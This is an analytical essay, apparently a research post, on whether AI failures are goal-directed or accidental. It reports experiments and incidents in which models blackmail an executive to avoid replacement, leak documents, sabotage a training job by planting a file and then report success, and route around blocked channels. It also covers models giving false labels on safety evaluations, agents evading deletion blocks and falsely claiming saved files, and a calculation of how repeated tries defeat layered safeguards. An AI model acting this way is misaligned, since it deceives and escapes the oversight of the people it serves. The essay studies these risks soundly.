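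Many of their examples were built to display the problem. As they acknowledge, such examples provide little information about how often it will arise in practice.

### A goal or only a habit

An agent that always runs to the right may not have a goal, because a rule such as "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce much the same behaviour. The agent does partly meet the definition used for the disk-cleaning agent, since it gets round obstacles in levels it has never seen and still reaches the end.

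Langosco and colleagues tested what the agent was moving towards by letting it pass through the wall at the end of the level. In all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. It was therefore following a direction, not heading for the wall or for the coin's old position. The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future points, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies. The agent in the game of keys and chests sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

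They also proposed a formal way to separate goals from habits. It compares two explanations of a recorded path:

p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | goal) × p(goal)

p_device(path) = Σ p(path | rule) × p(rule)

One definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two probabilities for the path a system takes. The first, p_agent, is the probability of that path if the system was pursuing one of a set of possible goals. The second is its probability if the system was following one of a set of fixed rules that link each observation to an action. A system shows goal misgeneralisation under this definition if p_agent is larger on average but the system earns little reward.

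On a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a direct path to the goal's old location came from an agent, and 0.07 for a path of mostly random moves. But the researchers built these paths themselves to imitate each kind of failure. They did not apply the method to the CoinRun agent, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

Shah and colleagues avoid the question by defining a goal through behaviour alone. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as pursuing that goal well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally. This makes their examples easy to classify, but it also makes the classification less useful for predicting what the system will do next. When circumstances change enough that a habit would stop working, a system with a goal looks for another route. By the stricter standard, the CoinRun agent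 is a borderline case between a systematic failure and a directed one. The experiments firmly establish that a system trained on a correct score can learn the wrong target, but they are much weaker evidence that it will pursue that target by whatever means it can find.

The same doubt applies to an early example from a language model. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of simple sums, each with two unknown numbers that the model had to ask the user about. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. They describe the wrong goal as asking at least one question before answering, but copying the pattern of the examples explains the model's behavior just as well.

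Shah and colleagues also gave the example of InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on people's ratings of its answers. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative even when this was harmful. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may have rewarded such answers. Shah and colleagues left open whether this was goal misgeneralisation.

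### Which failures survive training

Another argument is that developers look for behaviour that lowers a system's score and train it away. They would miss a wrong goal that still earns full marks, so such goals should cause a growing share of the failures that remain.

Suppose a new model can fail in 100 ways. Ninety of them lower its training score, and the other ten come from wrong goals that don't lower it. If developers remove 90% of the failures that lower the score, nine of those remain, and wrong goals cause 10 of the 19 failures left. If developers remove 99%, about one remains, and wrong goals cause 10 of the 11 left. The model is much safer overall, but most of its remaining failures are directed.

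The numbers are invented, and the failures that training selects for need not involve goals. They only need to leave the score intact. If no practice server had a folder with "tmp" in a misleading name, the agent that misreads such names would also get full marks, as would an agent with any other fixed flaw that training never triggers. Very rare slips can survive too, because they hardly affect the average score. The selection argument is therefore a good reason to distrust high scores, but it does not establish what share of the surviving failures come from wrong goals rather than from flaws that training never triggered.

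*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then judging how good those results are. Better predictions reduce failures caused by incompetence, but if the system's judgement is wrong, they also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a more capable agent managing a disk would recognise a misnamed folder from its contents, but it would also be better at getting past the lock on a database it was trying to delete.

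Shah and colleagues describe an extreme, hypothetical case involving two very capable AI systems. One does its task as intended. The other has a goal its developers would reject, but behaves well because it knows they would otherwise shut it down. The two act identically throughout training, so no score based on that behaviour can distinguish them. The case requires the second system to have both a lasting goal and a good understanding of its own training.

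The hot mess theory implies that systems like this are hard to produce. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that AI companies are already working hard to build agents that pursue a goal over long periods, and that objection applies here too. A commenter on the 2023 essay had similarly argued that less coherent systems will struggle to compete with coherent ones in the market, and possibly in training.

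Sohl-Dickstein replied, under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that as training drives a model's error towards zero, the model becomes a better optimiser and also comes into line with the training goal. That is true for situations that resemble training. But the CoinRun agent reached the coin reliably on its training levels and had still learned to run right, so a very low training error does not show which goal a system has. The disagreement is about how much the situations AI systems meet after release will differ from those in training, and neither the exam questions used by Hägele and colleagues nor the games used by Langosco and colleagues can resolve it.

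### Why many goals might favour seeking power

A wrong goal could be harmless, as with an agent that gives too much weight to keeping folders tidy. The worry about catastrophe depends on a further argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out at length in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022).

Carlsmith considers highly capable systems that make and carry out plans and understand how having or losing power would affect those plans. Power includes money, computing resources, influence over people and freedom from being shut down. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of these. A system with the goal of curing a disease and one with the goal of winning at chess would both fail if someone switched them off. So if such a system pursues a goal its developers did not intend, its plans will often include seeking power.

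Suppose a system could bring about any one of ten outcomes, one by letting its operators shut it down and the other nine only by continuing to run. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one that best serves the system's goal, then resisting shutdown best serves nine out of ten possible goals.

Training does not pick goals at random. Developers who reward a system for accepting shutdown are trying to give it goals that don't lead it to resist. Power also takes time and effort to acquire, so it is of little use for a goal a system can complete in an hour. Joseph Carlsmith thought each step in the argument that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe could fail. He first put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later at more than 10%.

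Sohl-Dickstein objected that only a supercoherent system would behave this way. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* replies with a thought experiment about the US Congress, which the survey participants had ranked as one of the least coherent institutions. If Congress could suddenly achieve almost anything it liked, it would still gather resources and protect its position. Seeking power may require some consistency, but much less than supercoherence.

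In a discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that an AI's incoherence doesn't imply that it is safe. People constantly kill amoebas with soap and bleach, usually without noticing, yet in Gwern's retelling of the essay's argument, an amoeba concludes that humans are too inconsistent to threaten amoebas. The hot mess theory is reassuring only if incoherence grows fast enough to cancel out the growth in AI's power, and nobody has shown that it does. Estimates of an AI's power may already reflect the effect of its incoherence, because a system that undermines its own plans also does worse on tests of what it can achieve.

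This is a strong reply to the claim that messy systems are safe, but weak evidence that their failures will be directed, because most of the amoebas die as a side effect of something else. Langosco, who had led the CoinRun experiments, dealt with direction more squarely in a comment on the essay. Humans are a hot mess, but they build roads and helicopters, which would never arise by accident. Langosco argued that a system good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it is a hot mess, and that its objectives need not be simple or easy to describe.

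### Blackmail in a simulated office

The best-known experiments on directed failure in language models place them in fictional jobs. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each played an assistant that oversaw a company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, the instructions gave the model the goal of serving American interests. The model then read that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive would replace the model that afternoon with a system that shared this outlook. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair.

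Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. To find the cause, the researchers removed parts of the story. In one version, the model had no assigned goal, and the new system would have the same priorities. In a separate scenario, the model kept its assigned goal and faced no threat, but a supposed competitor that shared the goal asked it for confidential military blueprints. The table shows results for six of the models, with 100 runs per condition.

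| Model | Blackmail, with assigned goal and threat | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaked blueprints, with assigned goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked the documents, in one of 100 runs. This is what we would expect if the failures were directed. A model that garbled its emails by chance, or misunderstood what counts as confidential, would have made the same mistakes in these control runs.

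The comparison also helps show where the models' goals came from. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing when it had no assigned goal, so its blackmail seems to have served the goal in its instructions rather than a wrong goal learned in training. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed almost as often without an assigned goal, which better fits the argument about power. Anthropic could not tell how much of this reflected a drive for self-preservation. Some models used poor reasoning to conclude that their own survival was in the company's interest, and others distrusted the claim that the new system had the same priorities.

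Claude Opus 4 leaked documents under all eight assigned goals, which included four pairs of opposites, though the rate varied by goal from 2% to 84% of runs. An explicit instruction not to misuse personal information reduced blackmail without eliminating it.

These scenes were highly artificial. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of the Claude models misbehave more often. They hinted that honest persuasion had failed and that nobody else could step in, which left harm as almost the only way to avoid failure. The prompts also placed the affair and the shutdown close together, and a model trained on human stories may tend to use a secret that was deliberately introduced into the story. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

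The rates therefore cannot be used to predict how often an AI office assistant will blackmail someone. The experiments do show that these models could choose a harmful act because it served a goal, and that many of them did so without anyone suggesting it.

### Sabotage and switching routes

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour on the original blackmail tests. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), looked for other failures in newer models. Another AI model played the people in each scene and ran the conversation. In one group of cases, models helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment. This was mostly misuse, because the models did what their user asked. In the other cases, models acted against the people they worked for.

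In one scenario, a model worked as a research agent at an AI company. Its team planned to train another model in a way that would suppress the internal patterns associated with introspection. The agent had objected, and the project lead had overruled it. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it. It found that the training program would load a particular local file without checking it, so it planted one full of zeros. The job finished normally but suppressed nothing. Gemini reported success, and it admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

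Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs of this scene and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 made one hidden change in 20 runs. The other ten models made no hidden changes in 200 runs, though all sometimes halted or altered the job without permission and told the team. Open interference is easier to correct than sabotage, but it still overrides a decision the agent had no authority to change.

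Another scene is a better test of whether a model has a goal, because the model met obstacles. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic that was about to publish a misleading safety result. It raised the problem with the responsible employee, the team lead and then the company's leadership, who said they had considered the matter. After the release, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message, and a channel shared with other companies did not let AI assistants post. Claude then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, listed the ways a person could get the information out, and helped her word a post for the shared channel.

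The model had three routes to the same outcome, and when one closed it moved to the next. The CoinRun agent never did anything as flexible. But this was a single striking case from a deliberate search, and the scene's instructions told the model to do the right thing even when it was hard. Across 13 models with 20 runs each, a model itself sent confidential information outside the company in only nine of 260 runs. That count excludes cases in which the model helped a person do it, because the researchers could not reliably score those automatically.

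Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so a model may have a low rate only because they did not find a scenario that would make it fail. Some models may also have detected that they were being tested. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

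### Whether the aims end with the task

Blackmail and sabotage can both be attempts to win a dispute within a single conversation. A sceptic could argue that a language model adopts whatever goal its prompt suggests and drops it when the conversation ends. If so, the model may fail in a directed way within a task but will not pursue a goal across tasks, and Carlsmith's argument would hardly apply to it.

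Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, either to help cause distress to AI systems or to help run mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether Claude had complied, and the correct answer was always no. One version of the prompt warned that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such behaviour out of future models. Another version said that the "compliant" label would have this effect instead. Each model made 90 judgements under each version.

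Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time with the original warning and 3.3% of the time with the reversed warning. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rate fell from 85.6% to 16.7%. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both versions, so the labels depended partly on what would happen to other models after the task. When the judges could decline to answer, most Claude models usually did, but several still sometimes gave the wrong label.

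Models from other companies gave the wrong label at most 14.4% of the time under the original warning. But the researchers had chosen topics on which Claude models tend to have strong views, and did not look equally hard for topics that might influence the other models. A stricter definition of compliance also cut Claude Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mainly because the model then refused to give a label in most cases.

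The effect also appeared in longer tasks. Lynch and colleagues had models run a whole safety test of another model and label the result at the end. With the original warning, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabeled the result in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 always labeled it correctly. With the reversed warning, none of the three made a mistake in 30 runs.

These models were protecting their habit of refusing harmful requests, which their developer had wanted. Giving false labels was an unacceptable way to protect it, because people rely on such labels to learn how a model behaves. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model's aims never extend beyond its current task. They are weaker evidence that a model pursues such an aim unprompted, because a sentence in the prompt spelled out the consequence. Without that sentence, Claude Mythos Preview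 still gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time. In the wrong answers the researchers inspected, however, the judges usually cited loopholes in the definition of compliance and did not mention training.

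## Whether directed failures do more harm than accidents

A directed failure isn't necessarily a severe one. The judges' false labels harmed nobody outside the experiment, while an accident such as a garbled path can destroy a customer database. But people usually protect valuable things in several ways at once, and an accident does serious harm only if it happens to get past all of them. A system that chooses its actions for their effects can change its approach when a safeguard stops it, which is a reason to expect more harm from directed failures.

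### Five safeguards

Suppose a company protects its customer database with a permission check, a filter for risky commands, a second model that reviews each plan, a human approval step and a delay before deletions take effect. Each safeguard independently lets through one in ten harmful commands. An accidentally harmful command then has a 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, chance of getting past all five.

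Now suppose an agent is trying to delete the database because that is the quickest way to free space, and it can try each safeguard up to 20 times. It fails all 20 tries at one safeguard with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so it gets past that safeguard with probability of about 0.88 and past all five with probability of about 0.52. The safeguards therefore stop this agent slightly less than half the time, although they stop almost every random error.

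Random errors recur too, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. A hundred separate random errors have only about a 0.1% chance of including one that passes all five safeguards. The agent also makes at most 100 tries, but it keeps its progress from one try to the next. Once it has permission to delete files, it can spend its remaining effort on the filter, then on the reviewer.

The calculation assumes that every try has a fresh one-in-ten chance. If the filter always blocks a certain command, sending the same command 20 times is no better than sending it once. But a capable agent can learn from each refusal, which would make its later tries more likely to succeed than its first. For a real system, 0.52 could therefore be much too high or too low.

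It also assumes that nobody notices the failed tries. Suppose instead that each failed try has a probability *d* of alerting an operator, who shuts the agent down. To get past a safeguard, the agent must have some number *k* of unnoticed failures, from 0 to 19, followed by a success:

Pr(pass one safeguard) = Σ 0.1 × [0.9(1 − *d*)]ᵏ

| Chance that a failed try ends the attempt (*d*) | Chance of passing one safeguard | Chance of passing all five |
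|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 52% |
| 1% | 83% | 38% |
| 10% | 52% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.02% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.001% |

If every failed try ends the attempt, the agent is no more likely to succeed than a random error. Catching even one failed try in ten reduces its chance of success from 52% to under 4%. If nobody noticed the failures, making every safeguard twice as strict, so that each lets through one command in twenty, would reduce it only to 11%. Against a single random error, the stricter safeguards make a breach 32 times rarer, but shutting down the agent after a blocked command doesn't help, because the command has already failed.

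Detection is harder than the table suggests. Agents often get error messages during ordinary work, so an operator who shut an agent down after each one would get little use from it. The operator has to distinguish an agent that is looking for a way past a safeguard from one that mistyped a command.

### Chance and an adversary

Security engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts Murphy's computer, which fails by chance, with Satan's computer, which an opponent controls and whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in *Security Engineering*, adds that the adversary does this repeatedly.

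Anderson and Needham wrote about cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of messages that let machines identify each other and approve transactions. In one of their examples, when customers stopped paying for satellite television, the broadcaster sent a message over the air telling the decoder to disable their card. Hackers replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked this message. A random fault in the chip would very probably have spoiled the picture or stopped the decoder. It would hardly ever have blocked the one message the customer wanted to avoid and left everything else working.

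In another case, a large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the bank's main computers were busy. Nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine wrote someone else's account number on his own card, entered his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. Ordinary wear on a magnetic strip would almost never produce another customer's valid account number.

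Both flaws were systematic, but they did little harm until someone looked for them. Such flaws can stay hidden for years. Needham co-designed a well-known protocol in 1978, and 17 years passed before anyone pointed out that an attacker between the two sides could relay messages and impersonate one side to the other. Honest users never send messages in that pattern, so normal use could not have revealed the flaw.

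Anderson and Needham report that in surveys of banks and electricity meters, most security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. Attackers seldom broke the encryption. An AI system with a wrong goal would probably also do much of its damage through ordinary bugs and carelessly granted permissions. Fixing these helps against both accidents and directed failures, but a developer who fixes only the flaws that accidents have revealed will miss many that a system with a goal could find.

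### Data breaches

If being directed makes failures worse, deliberate events should do more harm than accidents in records that include both. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) studied 2,253 publicly reported American data breaches of known size from 2005 to 2015. It classed a breach as negligent if someone exposed the records by accident, for example by losing a laptop, and as malicious if someone set out to get them. Negligent breaches were nearly twice as common as malicious ones.

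Malicious and negligent breaches had slightly different size distributions. A log-normal curve fitted the malicious breaches, while the negligent ones needed a version with an extra skew towards large breaches. The skew describes the shape of the distribution and not its overall scale, so it doesn't mean that negligent breaches were larger. Neither kind grew in size over the decade.

The largest breach in the data was the theft by criminals of 130 million card numbers from Heartland, a payment processor, in 2009. The thefts from the insurer Anthem (80 million records) and the retailer Home Depot (56 million) were also among the largest. But accidents can be as big. In 2009, the US National Archives sent a faulty hard drive for repair without wiping the records of about 76 million veterans. In 2019, a journalist reported that the website of First American, a title insurer, had left about 885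 million documents open to anyone who changed a digit in a web address.

Counting records probably understates the difference in harm between malicious and accidental breaches. Perhaps nobody ever read the veterans' records, whereas the Heartland thieves took card numbers to use them. The data may also be less complete for malicious breaches, because a thief has reason to avoid notice, while a company usually knows when it has lost a laptop. Edwards and colleagues cite informal surveys in which security professionals estimated that 60% to 89% of incidents go unreported.

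In larger databases of cyber losses, malicious events grew exponentially over two decades, whereas Edwards and colleagues found a steady frequency. The severity of losses did not change significantly. The breach record is better evidence that attackers can cause many incidents than that those incidents are unusually large.

### Airline deaths

Aviation has a better measure of harm, because investigators count deaths. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, recorded four fatal accidents in 2015, with 136 deaths. Its count excluded two deliberate acts that killed 374 people that year. A Germanwings co-pilot flew an airliner into a mountainside in France, and a bomb destroyed a Metrojet flight over Egypt. The deliberate acts killed an average of 187 people each, compared with 34 for the accidents.

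Accidents were unusually rare in 2015. From 2010 to 2014, the association counted an average of 17.6 fatal accidents and 504 deaths a year. That is about 29 deaths per accident, similar to the 2015 average, but accidents killed more people in a typical year than the two deliberate acts did in 2015. Many fatal accidents involve small aircraft or leave survivors, while a bomber can choose a full airliner and put the bomb where nobody is likely to survive.

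The figure of 187 overstates the harm of a typical deliberate attempt, though, because it excludes bombs that failed to explode and hijackings that ended without a death. The comparison also excludes accidents that killed nobody, as a fair one should, but attempts and accidents may turn deadly at very different rates.

The comparison of worst cases depends heavily on one day, 11 September 2001, when attacks killed 2,977 people besides the hijackers. That is about five times the toll of the deadliest aviation accident, the 1977 runway collision of two airliners in Tenerife, which killed 583. More than 2,700 of the victims of the attacks were in the buildings or on the ground. The hijackers hit three occupied buildings in one morning, whereas an airliner that goes out of control is very unlikely to hit a full office tower.

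If that day is excluded, accidents have the worse record. The next deadliest deliberate act was the bombing of Air India Flight 182 in 1985, which killed 329 people, and at least four accidents have killed more. Japan Airlines Flight 123, for example, crashed the same year because of a faulty repair seven years earlier, killing 520 people.

The Germanwings crash also shows how a person with a goal can use a safeguard to cause harm. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after 2001 to keep hijackers out. The co-pilot locked the door after the captain left, and the captain could not break it down.

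### How far human attackers are a guide

Unlike the hijackers of 2001, who wanted to kill people, an AI system with a wrong goal need not aim to harm anyone, so its failures would not usually be the most harmful ones available to it. The disk-cleaning agent's goal is to free space. If the company's backups are offline for one hour a week, an attacker who wants to ruin the company would wait for that hour to delete its files. A random deletion would fall in that hour about once in 168 times, and the agent's deletion is no more likely to, because the agent has no reason to wait for it.

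A limited goal can also limit the damage. An agent deleting files to free 300 gigabytes stops once it has freed that much, while a faulty script might go on deleting until someone stops it.

A system whose goal is indifferent to people can still harm them if it needs things they value. The largest folder on a server is more likely to be an important database than a folder picked at random. An agent that seeks money or computing power will go where people keep them. If people would otherwise stop it, it would also have a reason to act when they are least able to interfere, which is often when they are least able to limit the damage.

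Data thieves are a closer comparison to directed AI failures than terrorists are, because most thieves want something they can sell, and the harm to their victims is a side effect. The breach records contain some very large thefts but no clear sign that the typical theft is much larger than the typical accident. They moderately support the idea that goals make the worst cases worse, but there is little support in them for expecting every directed failure to be a disaster.

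Human attackers also have limits that an AI system might not have. They get tired, risk prison and usually start outside the system they are attacking, while an AI agent may already have the passwords. But today's agents often work within a single task, and an operator can delete a running copy. These differences could make a directed AI failure either more or less harmful than a human attack, so the human records are not enough to estimate how much more harm it would do than an accidental one.

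### The same mistake in every copy

Accidents can also get past several safeguards at once if the safeguards share a weakness. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. In the example of the five safeguards, suppose that one in 100 of the errors that pass the first safeguard do so because of a blind spot that the other four share. The chance that a random error passes all five is then about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. That is 100 times the original figure, although nothing in the system has a goal. A shared blind spot of that size would not be surprising if the agent, the filter and the reviewer all run on the same model.

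On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many would not restart until someone repaired them by hand. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack by the Russian military and one of the most expensive ever, at about $10 billion. The estimates cover different kinds of loss, but the accidental outage did damage on a similar scale to the deliberate attack.

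An accident can also be persistent, because any machine that keeps correcting towards a target can repeat its mistake. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, the software did this more than 20 times as the pilots kept pulling the nose back up. A second aircraft crashed less than five months later after the same software reacted to another false reading, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The software worked as designed, but on bad data, so the failure was systematic.

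Waymo's driverless cars are an example from AI. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that California barred them from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which did not yet have a fix.

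Like the agents that misread folder names, cars with the same software can all make the same mistake. Nothing in the public account suggests that the cars had a goal beyond completing their trips. Even the attempt to pass the patrol cars may have been routine driving, since driverless cars steer around stopped vehicles every day and the software may not have recognised that these were blocking the road on purpose.

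Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But an average over past miles is weak evidence about a day when thousands of cars meet the same unfamiliar situation. Shared software does let a company stop or correct every car with a single decision, though this safeguard would be less reliable if the copies of the software shared a goal that a correction would interfere with.

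### What experts expect

Few severe AI failures of either kind have been recorded so far, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the danger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

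For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how severe they expected the harm to be by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. The experts rated only risks they knew about.

Two of the risks in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT team's summary, roughly match the distinction between directed failures and other failures. The first, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", covers AI that acts against ethical standards or the goals of people, especially its designers or users. The second, "Lack of capability or robustness", covers AI that fails to perform reliably under varying conditions. Similar numbers of experts reported expertise in the first (125) and the second (127).

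The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals at about 17% if governments and companies take no new precautions, and at 9% if they take practical, cost-effective ones. With those precautions, the experts still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and only five risks exceeded 10%. Lack of capability or robustness was not among those five, so its chance was between 5% and 10%. AI pursuing its own goals was therefore at most about four percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe than lack of capability or robustness, and may have been slightly less likely. Neither was among the five risks with the highest average severity.

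The experts' comments help explain why accidents and directed failures could do similar amounts of harm. One expert thought that unreliable AI would most probably do less than catastrophic harm, but that a catastrophe was possible if critical infrastructure or defence systems relied on fragile AI components without a fallback. Another thought that AI over the next five years would consist mostly of many narrow agents, whose wrong goals would cause a large number of smaller harms.

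The experts also disagreed about where to draw the line between the two risks. One said a coding agent that deleted a table in a live database was pursuing its own goal, because the deletion served some step in its plan. Another doubted that today's AI tools can create their own goals at all. A separate risk, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", had the highest chance of catastrophe without new precautions, at 21.5%. Its definition includes misuse, wrong goals and accidental failure, so that figure probably includes some of the danger that experts see in directed failures.

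Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers. The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI pursuing its own goals. They may also have pictured very different events, since a $100 billion software outage that killed nobody and a disaster that killed a million people both counted as catastrophic.

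## What the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Experts can disagree about whether an AI agent that deleted a database had a goal. Incident records are now detailed enough to settle a few such disputes, but for many incidents the public sees only a screenshot and a complaint.

### Incidents reported on X

The largest collection comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) draws on 3,391,950 posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly unrelated to scheming, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored these from 0 to 9. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents with a score of at least 5.

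To score 5, the lowest qualifying score, a post needed a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looked misaligned, covert or both, so an incident could count as "scheming-related" without any concealment. An ordinary mistake also had to be a less plausible explanation, and the scoring model had to assume a mistake if in doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. About three-quarters therefore only just qualified, because the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the post's credibility was in some doubt.

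The rule is meant to exclude plain errors, so the total doesn't measure how common directed failures are relative to errors. A thousand agents could have accidentally deleted the wrong folder in the same five months without adding to the count.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more discussion of AI doesn't explain the increase by itself. Wider use of agents might explain it. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, came out in November 2025, and the big developers released several new coding models over the same winter. If five times as many people gave an agent access to their files, incidents would rise about fivefold even with no change in how each agent behaved. Shaffer Shane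 and colleagues did not know how often people used agents, so they could not calculate an incident rate.

The posts are also an unrepresentative sample. People who work with technology are overrepresented on X, and coding agents probably are too. Employees often can't publish what happens inside their companies, and users can't report deceptions they didn't notice. Screenshots can also be fake. To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.70 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings agreed with their consensus slightly better, at 0.77. The model therefore applied the rule about as well as people do, though both the model and the experts had only the posts to judge from.

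Shaffer Shane and colleagues admit that the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is "inherently blurred". Some individual incidents are easier to interpret than the total. The table sorts six of them, on the assumption that each account is accurate.

| What the agent did | Likeliest kind of failure | Confidence, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Met a block on deleting files and found another way to delete them | Directed | High: it changed its route to reach the same result |
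| Lost its access to a Discord chat and went on posting through another agent's account | Directed | High: it got round the restriction |
| While limited to making plans, started a second agent that could edit code | Directed | Fairly high: the extra step makes little sense except as a way round the limit |
| Deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop | Unclear | It may have overridden the commands, or not processed them until it had finished |
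| Twice confirmed that it had saved files it had never written to disk | Unclear | A false belief and a lie would look the same |
| Sent about $270,000 in tokens to a user who had manipulated it but asked for far less | Random or systematic | Fairly high: the manipulation explains a payment, but not one this large |

The one incident that scored 8 involved an agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such a post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues interpret the post as an attempt to get the code accepted, which would make the failure directed. That is plausible, but language models learn from many online quarrels in which an angry post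 often follows a rejection, so the agent may have continued a familiar pattern without choosing the post for its effect.

### Accidental deletions

In one case, a user told Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear a cache. The agent ran a delete command on the root of the D: drive instead of the project folder, and wiped the drive without asking for confirmation. The user lost years of photographs and client work. This was almost certainly an error, since the task didn't require deleting the photographs. It is harder to say whether the error was random or systematic without rerunning the task on a copy of the drive.

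In another case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran "terraform destroy", a command that removes all the cloud infrastructure listed in a project's files. It deleted a live service, including a database with two and a half years of student submissions. This was probably an error (moderate confidence), in which the agent misjudged what the command would cover. But the command was coherent and did what its name suggests, and an agent that wanted a quick clean start might have run it too.

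A third deletion is about equally likely to have been a forbidden shortcut or a systematic failure, and Amazon has not published enough detail to tell which. Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon used inside its cloud business, concluded that it was best to delete and rebuild an environment, and doing so caused a 13-hour outage. If Kiro had information that people depended on the environment and went ahead because rebuilding was easier, it took a forbidden shortcut. If it misclassified the environment as disposable, the failure was systematic.

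Shaffer Shane and colleagues think limited ability may explain the database deletions and the outage better than scheming. But these incidents are in their dataset, which means the scoring model rated an ordinary mistake as less plausible. The 698 incidents therefore probably include a fair number of errors, despite the rule meant to exclude them. The deletions are also among the more harmful incidents in the dataset, while many of the clearest evasions did little damage.

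### METR's collection

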